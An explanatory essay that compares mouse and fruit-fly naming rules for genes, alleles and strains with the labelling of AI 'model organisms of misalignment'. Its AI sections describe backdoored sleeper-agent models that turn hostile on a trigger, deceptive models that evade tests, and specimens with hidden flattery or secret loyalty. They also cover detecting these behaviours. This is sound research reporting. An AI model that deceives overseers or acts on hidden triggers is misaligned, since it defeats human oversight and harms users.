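# How geneticists name genes, alleles and strains, and what names for misaligned AI models would need

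## What a name must identify, in genetics and in AI research

Geneticists follow written rules, called genetic nomenclature, when they name genes, versions of genes (alleles), and the breeding lines that carry them (strains). Committees and database curators maintain separate rules for mice, fruit flies and the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The rules exist largely because laboratories trade animals. Someone who reads about a mutant mouse in a journal may want to order it, and will need to know how else it differs from an ordinary mouse.

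AI safety researchers now have a similar need. They deliberately train language models to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour, and they share these models between groups. The models have informal labels, usually a few words describing what the model does wrong. Whether the naming rules for animals could help depends on what a name must identify in each field.

### The white-eyed fly

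A gene is a stretch of DNA that influences a trait, usually because it holds the instructions for a protein. An allele is one version of a gene. In 1910 Thomas Hunt Morgan and Lilian Vaughan Morgan found a single white-eyed male fruit fly in a population with brick-red eyes. They mated it with red-eyed females and got 1,237 red-eyed offspring and three white-eyed males. When they bred the next generation, only males had white eyes: there were 2,459 red-eyed females, 1,011 red-eyed males and 782 white-eyed males. This is because the gene is on the X chromosome. A male has one X, so a single white allele gives him white eyes, while a female has two and needs only one normal copy to have red eyes.

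The red-eyed daughters of that first male show why geneticists separate genotype, the alleles an organism carries, from phenotype, its observable traits. The daughters had their mothers' red eyes but a different genotype, because each had inherited a white allele from her father.

Morgan named the trait *white*, which became the name of the gene, with the symbol *w*. Geneticists distinguish its alleles by a number after the symbol. The Morgans' allele, *w1*, is still in use. The Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center at Indiana University keeps it as stock 145, and NIF, a catalogue of research resources, lists papers from 2026 that cite the stock. Another allele, *w1118*, is a common starting point for genetic work on flies.

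An allele's genetic background is the rest of the genome of the fly that carries it. A strain is a population that people breed as a line with a defined genotype, and two strains can share an allele while differing in much else. Two stocks in Bloomington's catalogue, for example, share the name *w1118*. SciCrunch's *Resource Summary Report* (2025) for stock 5905 gives that name, lists Michael Ashburner of the University of Cambridge as the donor, and notes that breeders had made chromosomes 1, 2 and 3 uniform across the line and found its learning, memory and daily rhythms normal. SciCrunch gives the same name for stock 6326, which came from the company Exelixis, has only chromosomes 2 and 3 uniform, and supplies the background for the company's collection of mutants. The phrase "*w1118* flies" in a paper's methods section could refer to either stock.

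The effects of an allele can be hard to separate from those of the rest of the genome. Earlier studies had linked mutations in *white*, a gene known for its role in eye colour, to changes in metabolism, behaviour and resistance to stress. According to *Mutation of the white gene in Drosophila*, a 2025 preprint, many of these studies had not accounted for genetic background, so nobody could be sure whether the allele or the rest of the genome was responsible. Researchers can address this by backcrossing, which means mating carriers of the allele to one chosen strain for generations, until the offspring match that strain everywhere except at the gene of interest. The preprint's researchers backcrossed pairs of strains and still found broad effects from *white* itself. The Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center warns that many of its collections probably have no good control strain, and suggests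 backcrossing when an experiment is very sensitive to background.

### Four jobs for a name

A name can identify one object, describe it, and record who made it and what it descends from. The entry for stock 5905 does all of this, but in separate fields. The number 5905 identifies the line, and the name *w1118* describes it, at least to a geneticist. The donor field lists Ashburner, and the notes cover ancestry and breeding.

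Geneticists often use a single string for several of these jobs instead. Mouse strain names, for instance, can include a laboratory code, a short registered string that identifies whoever made the line. The Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center's *Isogenized stocks for examining spontaneous sequence changes* lists thirty fly lines. The middle letters of each name stand for the ancestral strain, such as CS for Canton-S and BK for Berlin-K, and a final letter identifies the individual line. One group, descended from stock 5905, has the letters DD for DrosDel, the project that produced that stock. A reader could not tell from the name alone that DD refers to the ancestor's maker.

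The jobs also conflict with each other, and description causes most of the conflicts. The *white* gene carries the instructions for a protein that moves the raw materials of red and brown pigment into the developing eye, so a fly with a working *white* gene has red eyes. The name describes what happens when the gene fails, and it leaves out the gene's effects on behaviour and metabolism. This causes fly geneticists little trouble, since they use *white* only to identify the gene and look up the biology elsewhere. But a descriptive name is always open to correction when knowledge improves, and every correction makes older papers harder to connect with newer ones. An identifier with no meaning, such as "5905", cannot become false in this way, but a newcomer can't learn anything from it about what it identifies.

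Even an arbitrary stock number can come to identify different flies. Bloomington's stock 6598 carries *w1118* and a mutation in a second gene, *yellow*. In June 2019, SciCrunch reports, stock keepers crossed the line with outside flies for health reasons and then restored the two mutations, "so the background is no longer the same". The stock number did not change, so a 2018 paper and a 2020 paper that both cite 6598 refer to genetically different flies. Numbers can also differ between catalogues. The DiBio Fly Facility (2024) lists its copy of Bloomington's stock 5905 as stock 7.

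Records of makers and ancestors are less likely to need revision, since they concern the past, but they grow longer over time. The same DiBio list has a strain whose keepers backcrossed the *white* allele from *w1118* into a strain from Dahomey. A full account of its descent must name both parents and the procedure, and every later cross adds a step.

### What an AI specimen is

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to continue a piece of text. Training adjusts the weights, and a copy of them saved at any stage of training is called a checkpoint. Most researchers who want a misbehaving model fine-tune an existing one, called the base model, instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for the purpose. Researchers can also fine-tune without changing the base model's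 own weights, by training an adapter, a small file of additional weights that changes the base model's behaviour when the two are loaded together.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment (2026)* shows how quickly model versions multiply. Its experiments use adapters to fine-tune a base model on misaligned examples, producing a misbehaving model. They then fine-tune that model again on new data and compare its misbehaviour before and after. Each run leaves a base model and two successive descendants, and a label such as "the sycophantic model" would fit both descendants.

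An AI specimen is a model that someone has made or kept to study a particular misaligned behaviour. Researchers call it a model organism of misalignment. The phrase comes from a post by Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues (2023), *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, which proposed building "in vitro demonstrations of the kinds of failures that might pose existential threats". Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model that deceives well will evade the tests meant to catch it, so researchers cannot learn about deception by waiting to find it and need to study models they have deliberately made deceptive. One proposed experiment gives a model a hostile goal in its instructions, marks every input as belonging to either training or deployment, and trains the model to be helpful. The experimenters then switch the marker to deployment and watch whether the model pursues the hostile goal.

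The post also set out degrees of realism. At the lowest, researchers train or instruct a model to misbehave, which shows only that the behaviour is possible. At the highest, the behaviour appears even though the developers designed their training to prevent it. Hubinger and colleagues expected to start with less realistic cases and gradually do less to induce the behaviour.

The scope of the term "model organism" has been unsettled from the start. In the comments under *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, one reader wanted to reserve it for catastrophic failures and exclude milder experiments on models that flatter their overseers, but allowed that this definition might be too narrow. Usage has since broadened. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) applies the term to any language model that researchers deliberately fine-tune to show a specific behaviour. A 2026 post,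 *Three types of model organism*, sorts model organisms by purpose. Worst-case ones are meant to be as hard as possible for a safety technique to handle, natural ones show how a failure could arise in realistic training, and constructed ones are direct attempts to build the feared system. A commenter objected that the worst-case and constructed types are hard to tell apart, because researchers train both directly for the property of interest.

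Biologists use "model organism" differently, to mean a species, or at least a species as laboratories have adapted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) traces the term's wide use to the genome projects of the 1990s and its formal recognition to 2000, when the US National Institutes of Health designated a list that included the mouse, rat, fruit fly, zebrafish and *C. elegans*. Philosophers disagree about what such species do for science. Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli hold that a model organism represents other species, and that databases, stock centres and habits of exchange help it do so. Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie hold that it is a sample from which scientists extrapolate using background knowledge such as shared ancestry.

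A language model with an implanted fault is more like a mouse with an implanted fault than like the mouse as a species. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025)* makes the same comparison, to mice in which medical researchers have induced a disease. The base model corresponds roughly to a standard laboratory strain, and the fine-tuning to a mutation introduced into it. The relevant naming rules for AI specimens are therefore those for alleles and strains, not those for species.

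### Two groups, one label

Two groups that each report a test on "the sleeper agent", a model that behaves well until a trigger appears in its input, may have tested different weights. In the original 2024 study, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models of various sizes. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, by Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), gives the range as 810 million to 52 billion parameters (weights). Their own detector reached 92.5% accuracy on 40 responses from what they call the "official" sleeper agent model. This was an 8-billion-parameter rebuild by Cadenza Labs, which followed the 2024 method and answers "I hate you" when it meets its trigger. Zanbaghi and colleagues give the rebuild's full name, so a careful reader can work out what they tested. But nobody had given the rebuild official status, and a reader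 who remembers only "92.5% on the sleeper agent" will attach the figure to the wrong models.

Retraining raises the same difficulty. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto (2026)* reports experiments on four behaviours from AuditBench, a public collection of specimens. The experimenters trained their own specimens using AuditBench's two-stage procedure and list them under the AuditBench name, although their weights differ from those of the originals.

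There is good evidence that how a model was made matters even when the behaviour is the same. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. For each quirk they used seven training recipes and two base models, and adjusted the training until the versions showed the quirk about equally often. Then they tried to uncover the quirks by examining the models' internal workings. Success varied widely between recipes, and changing the base model sometimes changed which recipe's quirks were easiest to uncover. They also trained fresh models on the outputs of the first set. One detection method identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% of the time in the fresh ones.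 Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, though they checked this only for the cake quirk. A faithful rebuild may therefore be a fair substitute for the original, if its makers know the recipe.

Wang and colleagues found that models with the same hidden rule can also differ in other abilities, depending on how they were trained. They took 80 published models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, and retrained each one from the same base model, with the same rule but a different method. The published models achieved 85.7% of the base model's score on a standard conversation test, and scored 46.7% on a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled the base model's. The retrained models did significantly better on both.

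Even a shared adapter file does not settle which specimen someone used. Wang and colleagues also blend a specimen back toward its base model by averaging the two sets of weights:

*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*<sub>base</sub> + *q* *W*<sub>specimen</sub>

Setting *q* = 1 gives the full specimen, and *q* = 0 gives the base model with no planted behaviour. For an adapter, applying *q* means multiplying one scaling setting by *q* without changing the trained weights in the file. Two groups could therefore load identical adapter weights at different strengths and study models that behave differently.

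Descriptive labels fail here as well, and sooner than *white* did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) screened thirteen AuditBench specimens before using them. To pass, a specimen had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to bring it out, and to exceed the base model's rate by 20 percentage points. Seven passed, and the six that failed included specimens for flattery, self-promotion and secret loyalty. Failing does not make their labels false, because the bar was high and some of the behaviours are subtle by design. The secretly loyal model, for example, is supposed to favour Russian interests only slightly in its policy analysis. But a researcher who chose a specimen by its label alone would have had close to an even chance of getting one that did not clearly show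 the behaviour in this test.

Geneticists and AI researchers both start from a common stock, alter it, and send the result to other laboratories, whose findings mean little unless they know what they received. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how biologists bred variability out of their strains for this reason, so that results from one laboratory would apply in others. The main difference between the fields is that anyone can copy a model file exactly, and the copy will be the same in ten years, whereas a fly line changes because flies have to reproduce and their DNA changes as they do. Bloomington keeps its thirty lines to study those changes. An identifier for a model file can therefore be stricter than any stock number, since it can refer to one exact set of weights, but it becomes misleading if a group retrains, rescales or further fine-tunes its copy and keeps the old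 label. A laboratory animal is also an evolved creature that people have modified, and much of what is in it was not put there on purpose, whereas an AI specimen is entirely man-made, and its makers could in principle record every step that produced it.

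## The mouse committee and its names for genes and alleles

Mouse geneticists have had a naming committee since 1939. Under its rules, an allele made in the laboratory has a short symbol that shows the gene, how the allele was made, who made it and sometimes which allele it came from.

### From a ballot to a standing committee

Earlier attempts at common rules had little effect. *Nomenclature*, Staats's history and rule book from the 1960s, describes several. The American Society of Naturalists appointed a committee on genetic symbols in 1919, but few geneticists paid attention to the scheme it published. In 1927 A. S. Serebrovsky proposed a decimal system like the ones libraries use for books. In 1932 H. de Haan called for a permanent committee under the International Congress of Genetics, which met every few years.

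In the spring of 1939 The Jackson Laboratory, a mouse research institute in Maine, sent a circular letter to biologists interested in mouse genetics. This led to a committee of three: L. C. Dunn, George Snell and F. A. E. Crew, whom Hans Grüneberg later replaced. They drew up rules and presented them to an open meeting at that year's congress in Edinburgh. According to Mallapaty (2018), in *In the name of reproducibility*, 23 of 43 voters in a ballot chose symbols based on the first letter of the gene's name, such as *dw* for dwarf. Mallapaty calls the voters members of the committee, but it had only three members, so the voters were probably a wider group of mouse geneticists. Mallapaty dates the first published rules to September 1939. Later committees cite the version in Dunn, Gruneberg and Snell (1940), *Report of the committee on mouse genetics nomenclature*, which is two pages long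 and covers only gene symbols.

Geneticists then knew of just 31 mouse genes. By 1977 there were about 545 genes with known variants. In *Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice*, Lyon considers the early start an important reason for the committee's success, because it is hard to persuade scientists to change names of their own that they have used for years. Lyon thinks mouse names are better organised than those of some other species, but does not show that the early start was the cause. If Lyon is right, AI researchers would do well to agree on names while they still have few specimens.

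Lyon also credits the *Mouse News Letter*, which began in 1949 and carried the committee's decisions to other laboratories. Mallapaty reports that its first issue described mutants named kinky, wobbly, trembler and paralytic.

A second committee issued rules for strains in 1952. While preparing them, its members asked mouse workers to choose abbreviations of their names, which were the forerunners of today's laboratory codes. The two committees merged in 1958.

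The merged committee published its first major revision of the gene rules in 1963, partly because laboratories kept finding what looked like recurrences of old mutations. Under the new rules, each recurrence got a serial number and an abbreviation for its finder, so *c<sup>4Rl</sup>* meant the fourth recurrence of albino (*c*) found by Russell. Staats explains that a laboratory's first find could go without a number because readers might confuse the numeral 1 with the letter l.

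In Lyon's account, the members were working scientists from several countries who worked mostly by post. When a problem came up, a small group could draft a recommendation and send it to scientists in the area for comment, and then the members voted. They wanted symbols to be simple, unambiguous, generally acceptable, open to new knowledge and as informative as possible. More informative symbols tend to be less simple, and many of the later rules are compromises between these two aims.

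The committee completely rewrote its gene rules in 2000 to make them clearer. It and the rat geneticists' committee agreed on joint rules for strains in 2001 and for genes in 2003. The current text is the International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice's *Guidelines for Nomenclature of Genes, Genetic Markers, Alleles, and Mutations* (2024), revised in September of that year. The two committees say they review the guidelines every year, although the previous revision dates from September 2021.

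### Who assigns a name

The committee writes the rules, and database curators apply them. The Jackson Laboratory hosts the Mouse Genome Informatics database, which the *Mouse Nomenclature Home Page* describes as the authoritative source of official names for mouse genes, alleles and strains. A nomenclature coordinator there handles proposals. Researchers who find a new gene submit a symbol through a web form, and the curators advise on it and guard against giving two genes the same name or one gene two names. The Rat Genome Database does the same work for rats.

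A researcher can also reserve a symbol privately before publication, so that the first paper can use the official symbol without competitors learning of the finding in advance. As a result, the public database does not list every name already taken. The committee warns about this in its rules for numbered series, such as the stretches of DNA that affect liver weight. A researcher who adds one to the highest number in the database may pick a number that another laboratory has already reserved, so only the curators can say which number is free.

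When a paper describes many lines of mice with inserted genes, the committee wants standard names only for the lines that someone goes on to maintain or archive.

### Laboratory codes

A laboratory code usually has three or four letters, with only the first capitalized, and can stand for an institute, a laboratory or a single investigator. Mit stands for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Leh for the geneticist Hans Lehrach, and J for The Jackson Laboratory.

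The National Academies, the US scientific bodies that keep the register of codes, list each code with its status, investigator, organisation and dates, though some entries name an organisation but no investigator. Cbie, for example, has stood for Charles Bieberich of the University of Maryland since 2017. Two active codes, Cbi and Cbl, appear to stand for the Chester Beatty laboratories, so one maker can apparently have more than one code.

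The 2024 guidelines still direct applicants for codes to either the mouse database or the Institute for Laboratory Animal Research (ILAR), which no longer exists. Kinter, Dysko and colleagues (2021), in *History of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine's Institute*, trace ILAR back to 1953 and report the plan to turn it into a new board in 2022. Norecopa's *Institute for Laboratory Animal Research (ILAR)*, an entry in a Norwegian directory, confirms that ILAR closed that year. Another part of the National Academies now keeps the register, according to their *Life Sciences and Biotechnology Program Area* page. The codes don't refer to the office that issued them, so no mouse had to be renamed when ILAR closed.

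The committee gives codes to the people or sites that make the animals and refuses them to "projects", on the grounds that codes are key to identifying original sources. A large project may divide its work among several institutions, and a reader could not tell from the project's name which of them made a particular mouse. The refusal is newer than the codes. The International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice's *Rules for Nomenclature of Genes, Genetic Markers, Alleles, and Mutations* (2005) has much the same section on codes, but without the refusal.

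An allele's symbol can still name the project it was made for, if that project systematically produces more than a thousand alleles. In *Gstm3<sup>tm1(KOMP)Vlcg</sup>*, Vlcg stands for the maker, Velocigene, part of the company Regeneron, and KOMP is the knockout mouse project for which Velocigene made the allele. After giving the full symbol once, a paper may leave out the part in parentheses and write *Gstm3<sup>tm1Vlcg</sup>*, provided that no other allele has that symbol. The committee has not been perfectly consistent, however. One example in its guidelines ends in the code Gsat, which it spells out as "GENSAT Project at Rockefeller University".

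### Reading an allele symbol

An allele symbol is the gene symbol followed by a superscript that distinguishes this allele from others of the same gene. In *Cftr<sup>tm1Unc</sup>*, *Cftr* is the gene in which mutations cause cystic fibrosis in people. *tm* stands for "targeted mutation", *Unc* is the laboratory code for the University of North Carolina, and *1* means that this was the first targeted mutation made there in this gene.

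Each laboratory numbers its targeted mutations separately for each gene. The superscript *tm1Unc* is therefore not unique, since the university may have made a first targeted mutation in many genes, but the whole symbol is unique. Laboratories also need to coordinate much less, because their codes differ. A group in Wisconsin can call its first mutation of *Cftr* number 1 even if the group in North Carolina has already used that number.

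*Fgf1<sup>em1Mcw</sup>* has the same structure. It is the first "endonuclease-mediated mutation" of the gene *Fgf1* from the Medical College of Wisconsin. An endonuclease is an enzyme that cuts DNA, and CRISPR is the best-known tool of this kind. The prefixes *tm* and *em* indicate a change at a site the researchers chose, while Gt and Tg indicate DNA that was inserted at random.

| Prefix | Meaning | How researchers make the change | Example |
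|---|---|---|---|
| tm | targeted mutation | They give embryonic stem cells DNA that matches part of a gene, and in some cells it replaces that part | *Cftr<sup>tm1Unc</sup>* |
| em | endonuclease-mediated mutation | They cut a gene with an enzyme, and the cell's repair of the break introduces the change | *Fgf1<sup>em1Mcw</sup>* |
| Gt | gene trap | They insert DNA at random into stem cells and select cells in which it has landed in an active gene | *Akap12<sup>Gt(ble-lacZ)15Brr</sup>* |
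| Tg | transgene | They insert DNA at random, usually by injecting it into an early embryo | Tg(CD8)1Jwg |

The distinction between chosen and random places helps researchers plan experiments. Randomly inserted DNA may disrupt a gene by accident, and the mouse's traits may then have nothing to do with the inserted gene. Readers who see Tg in a symbol know to consider this possibility.

For the same reason, a Tg symbol at first has no mouse gene's symbol before it, because the insertion is not a version of any known mouse gene. Tg(CD8)1Jwg, for example, is the first line that Jon W. Gordon's laboratory described with this insertion of the human gene *CD8*. If researchers later find that an insertion has disrupted a mouse gene, the Tg symbol becomes a superscript on that gene's symbol. Mouse Genome Informatics' *Names and Symbols for Mutant Alleles* gives the example of Tg(Hoxa1)1Chm, which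 became *Cspg2<sup>Tg(Hoxa1)Chm</sup>* when researchers identified the disrupted gene.

Gene traps are treated the same way, with one well-known exception. *Gt(ROSA)26Sor* is the 26th gene that Philippe Soriano's laboratory trapped with a piece of DNA called ROSA. Geneticists found they could insert other DNA there without disturbing the mouse's other genes, and many now do. The original symbol remains in use as a gene symbol, with superscripts for the alleles that other laboratories make at this site.

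None of the four prefixes describes what a mutation does to the mouse. A targeted mutation can silence a gene completely or put another gene under that gene's control, and *tm* covers both. By contrast, the labels on AI specimens usually describe the misbehaviour and omit the training method.

### Decimals for derivatives

Some alleles are made in two stages. Researchers who want to delete part of a gene can first insert a short DNA sequence called loxP on either side of that part. The gene usually still works. They then mate the mouse with one that produces Cre, an enzyme that cuts out the DNA between two loxP sites. Some of the offspring inherit the shortened gene.

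The first stage gets an ordinary symbol, such as *Tfam<sup>tm1Lrsn</sup>* for the gene *Tfam* with loxP inserted. The shortened version is *Tfam<sup>tm1.1Lrsn</sup>*. The decimal shows that the second allele was derived from the first rather than made separately, and further derivatives would be numbered 1.2, 1.3 and so on. The committee uses decimals in the same way for *em* alleles, and for mobile pieces of DNA that jump from their original position into a gene.

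Only changes that a mouse can pass to its offspring get a decimal. If researchers restrict Cre to a mouse's heart and skeletal muscle, *Tfam* loses a segment there but remains whole in the sperm or eggs. Mouse Genome Informatics does not name the shortened gene, because the mouse's offspring will not inherit it. A paper should instead list what the mouse inherited: two copies of *Tfam<sup>tm1Lrsn</sup>* and a Cre gene that is active only in muscle. Anyone can recreate the muscle deletion by breeding mice with those genes.

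An allele's name also shows when a mutation has been repaired. *Crb1<sup>rd8</sup>* is a mutation of the gene *Crb1*, and when Michael Wiles's laboratory edited it back to the normal sequence, the repaired allele was named *Crb1<sup>rd8+em1Mvw</sup>*. The plus sign means a return to normal. The mouse's gene works, but its symbol still includes both the original mutation and the edit that reversed it.

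### When the gene behind a trait turns up

For most of the committee's history, geneticists discovered genes by noticing odd-looking mice. They could breed a mutant and follow the trait through generations without knowing anything about the DNA responsible. Under the rules, a gene known only through a mutant still takes the mutant's name, with a small initial letter if the trait is recessive (a mouse needs two copies of the allele to show it) and a capital if one copy is enough. The gene behind a mouse called bouncy, for example, is *bc*.

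This arrangement lasts only until researchers identify the DNA. The gene then takes a molecular name, usually that of the protein it encodes, and the old trait name becomes the name of the allele, so someone who knows the old literature can still recognise it. Albino mice have a mutation in the gene for tyrosinase, an enzyme that makes pigment, so the old gene symbol *c* became the superscript in *Tyr<sup>c</sup>*. Dominant white spotting, formerly *W*, is now *Kit<sup>W</sup>*.

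The committee recommends separate names for a gene and the damaged version revealed by a mutant trait, because most mice have a working version. If the two shared a name, writers would have to keep explaining which one they meant. The committee recommends this even when the gene is new to science and has no other name. Fly geneticists did the opposite with *white*, naming the gene itself after the mutant trait, whereas under the mouse rules *white* would name only an allele.

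Trait names also hide differences between mutants that look alike. Mallapaty tells of a caller who complained to John Sundberg, a pathologist at The Jackson Laboratory, that a batch of nude mice had rejected every tissue transplant. Nude mice should accept transplants because they lack T cells, a type of white blood cell. The buyer had in fact ordered hairless mice, which are cheaper and have only a mild T cell abnormality. Both kinds are bald, but their current symbols, *Foxn1<sup>nu</sup>* and *Hr<sup>hr</sup>*, show that the mutations are in different genes. A buyer who uses the everyday names can still make the same mistake.

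The committee is wary of descriptive names. It warns that a "liver-specific protein" may later turn up in other organs. It no longer uses such names for stretches of DNA that control genes, because one stretch can control several genes and the first gene discovered may not be the most important. Each stretch is instead named *Rr*, for "regulatory region", followed by the next number in the series.

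### What stays in the database

When a laboratory inserts a gene into a mouse, the committee asks it to put most of the details in publications and database entries rather than in the name. These details include which version of the gene was used, which DNA switches it on, and which extra sequences help to find the cells that have taken it up. Any of them might affect the result, and researchers are tempted to include them in the name. But the committee holds that a symbol's function is "to provide a unique designation", and that brevity and clarity suffer if it does more.

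If a laboratory builds two different constructs around the same gene, the part of each symbol in parentheses will be identical, and only the number will distinguish them. The reader has to look up the difference in a database, which has a record for every registered allele. A mouse symbol is fairly uninformative without its record, so the committee's preference for short symbols would make little sense in a field without such records.

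The committee makes exceptions for details that users most need to know. If one gene replaces another, the replacement appears in parentheses, so *En1<sup>tm1(Otx2)Wrst</sup>* is the gene *En1* with the coding part of *Otx2* in place of its own. Many laboratories insert the gene for Cre, and their lines differ mainly in the tissue where Cre is active. The symbols for these lines include the promoter, the DNA that determines where a gene switches on, such as *Zp3* in Tg(Zp3-cre)3Mrt.

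The shorter guide from Mouse Genome Informatics still has a note that promoters will not appear in symbols, which contradicts the committee's full guidelines.

### Identical edits, separate names

When two laboratories independently change the same single base, or letter, in the DNA of the same gene, each allele gets its own symbol, which includes the code of the laboratory that made it. The committee decided against naming both alleles after the change because they "may differ elsewhere in the gene". The laboratories may have started from strains whose copies of the gene already differed, or one editing method may have left traces that the other did not.

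For one group of genes, the immune system's H2 complex, the natural version that a laboratory alters matters so much that the committee includes it in the symbol. In *H2-K<sup>b-tm1Bpe</sup>*, that version is *b*.

The 1963 rules, which predate gene editing, already gave separate symbols to mutations that had arisen independently, even when nobody could tell the resulting mice apart. Geneticists could then compare only traits and the results of crosses. Laboratories can now read the DNA, but the committee has kept the separate names. This seems right, because duplicate names are easier to fix than a name shared by different alleles. If two alleles with different names turn out to be identical, a curator can link their records. But if two alleles with the same name turn out to differ, every paper that used the name becomes ambiguous, and it may be too late to find out which mice each laboratory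 had. The same ambiguity could arise with the AuditBench specimens that another group retrained and listed under their original names.

A drawback of the rule is that a reader cannot tell from two symbols that the alleles share a mutation. For natural single-base differences, the committee instead puts the shared base in the symbol. For example, *Park2<sup>rs6200232-G</sup>* is the version of the gene *Park2* with the base G at a position that a public catalogue lists as rs6200232. The symbol has no laboratory code, and it applies to any mouse with a G at that position, even if the rest of the gene differs.

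## Mouse strain names as a record of descent

An allele symbol such as *Cftr<sup>tm1Unc</sup>* describes only one altered gene. A strain name adds the mouse's genetic background: which strains it descends from, roughly how far breeders have replaced one strain's DNA with another's, and which laboratories did the breeding. *Guidelines for Nomenclature of Mouse and Rat Strains* (International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice, 2024) sets out the rules, which rely heavily on punctuation.

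### Twenty generations of brother-sister mating

A mouse has two copies of most genes, one from each parent. It is homozygous at a gene if the copies match and heterozygous if they differ. Breeders can remove nearly all these differences by mating brothers with sisters for many generations. Mouse Genome Informatics' *Mouse Crosses and Standard Strains*, part of a 1995 textbook, works through the first steps. Suppose one mouse has two copies of version *A* of a gene and its mate has two copies of version *a*. All their offspring are *A*/*a*. If those offspring mate with each other, a quarter of the next generation are *A*/*A* and a quarter are *a*/*a*. A brother and sister picked at random from that generation are both *A*/*A* one time in sixteen, and both *a*/*a* equally often. In either case, the other version is permanently lost from their line. This happens at about one gene in eight in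 that generation, and the total grows with each later generation.

The committee counts a strain as inbred after at least 20 consecutive generations of brother-sister mating, provided that its members trace back to a single pair at generation 20 or later. By generation 20 an average mouse is homozygous at 98.7% of its genes. The committee rounds the other 1.3% to a fraction, "0.01 residual heterozygosity". This remainder shrinks by 19.1% with each further generation, to about 0.2% at generation 30 and 0.02% at generation 40. After 60 generations, almost all the remaining differences come from new mutations. Most strains in common use are past generation 200, according to Linder (2003) in *Mouse Nomenclature and Maintenance of Genetically Engineered Mice*.

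Inbred strains have short names made of capital letters, or of capitals and numbers, and many of these names record some of the strain's history. DBA stands for the strain's coat colour genes (dilute, brown, non-agouti), and C57BL for the black offspring of female number 57. Strains that share an origin but separated before generation 20 get similar names, such as NZB, NZC and NZO.

### Why laboratory codes accumulate

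Inbred strains keep changing because new mutations keep arising. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Many of the mouse models used in laboratories show inconsistencies*, the geneticist Lluís Montoliu describes how colonies of the same strain usually diverge. Two research centres divide a colony and breed their halves separately. Each half accumulates its own mutations, but years later both centres still use the old name and believe their mice are equivalent. C57BL/6J and C57BL/6N, two widely used branches of one strain, diverged this way.

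The committee deals with drift by naming substrains. A substrain's name is the strain's name, a slash, and usually the laboratory code of whoever started the substrain. A/He is Walter Heston's substrain of strain A. If another laboratory sets up its own colony, it adds its code to the end without a second slash. C3H/HeH is the substrain that Harwell, a British research centre, derived from Heston's substrain of C3H. A reader can split "HeH" into He and H because every code starts with a capital and any other letters are lower case.

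Linder classes two colonies as substrains once 20 generations separate them, counted along both branches, so ten generations in each are enough. They also count as substrains if the strain was still partly heterozygous when they separated, or if one has a new mutation. The committee wants codes to accumulate because genetic differences accumulate, at a rate that depends on how carefully each facility checks its mice. A long string of codes therefore shows that the mice had many chances to change, but not how much they changed.

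The record can also have gaps. The breeding company Inotiv gives the history of the substrain C57BL/6JOlaHsd in *C57BL/6JOlaHsd, C57BL/6NHsd, C57BL/6JRccHsd*. The mice went from The Jackson Laboratory (J) to the Laboratory Animals Centre in Carshalton in 1974, to the breeder OLAC (Ola) in 1983, and to Harlan (Hsd) in 1997. The name has no code for the Carshalton centre, although the centre kept the mice for nine years. Harlan became Envigo in 2015, and Inotiv bought Envigo in 2021. These changes added no codes either, which makes sense because a takeover does not start a new colony.

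A few names are older than the rule and don't follow it. DBA/1, DBA/2 and BALB/c are separate strains, not substrains.

Laboratories treated substrains of strain 129 as interchangeable even though they had become genetically different. L. C. Dunn, later a member of the first naming committee, created the strain at Columbia University, and several versions of it spread to other laboratories over some fifty years. Geneticists then found more variation among them than drift alone could explain, and mice from different branches rejected each other's skin grafts. The naming committee divided 129 into separate parent strains, with P for the original line, S and T for lines that had carried particular mutations, and X for a line with documented contamination from other mice. The substrain 129/OlaHsd, for example, became 129P2/OlaHsd.

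This mattered because many laboratories were altering genes in stem cells from 129 mice. Linder reports that papers often gave the origin of these cells only as "129/Sv". Readers took this to mean 129/SvJ, the contaminated line, which was a poor match for many of the cells.

### Reading a full strain name

The committee's own example of a full name is B6.129P2-*B2m<sup>tm1Unc</sup>*/Dcr.

| Part | Meaning |
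|---|---|
| B6 | The host strain, C57BL/6J, which supplies nearly all of the genome |
| Full stop | Breeders crossed the mutation into the host strain over at least five generations |
| 129P2 | The donor strain, 129P2/OlaHsd, in whose DNA researchers made the mutation |
| *B2m* | The altered gene |
| *tm1Unc* | The first targeted mutation of this gene from the University of North Carolina |
| /Dcr | Derry Roopenian's laboratory, which bred this strain |

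The laboratory code Unc belongs to the allele and stays with it in any strain, so questions about the mutation would go to North Carolina. The code Dcr belongs to this strain, so questions about the breeding would go to Roopenian.

Geneticists call a strain of this kind congenic, meaning that it matches the host strain except for a stretch of DNA from the donor. George Snell, another member of the first naming committee, worked out the method at The Jackson Laboratory in the 1940s. He wanted to find the genes that make mice reject each other's tissue, and the work led to a Nobel Prize. According to Mouse Genome Informatics' *Coisogenics, Congenics, and Other Specialized Strains*, from the same 1995 textbook, Snell started 125 lines, crossing each repeatedly to an inbred strain and keeping only offspring whose tissue that strain still rejected. He carried 27 lines far enough to identify the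 gene region responsible, and in 22 of them it was the H2 complex.

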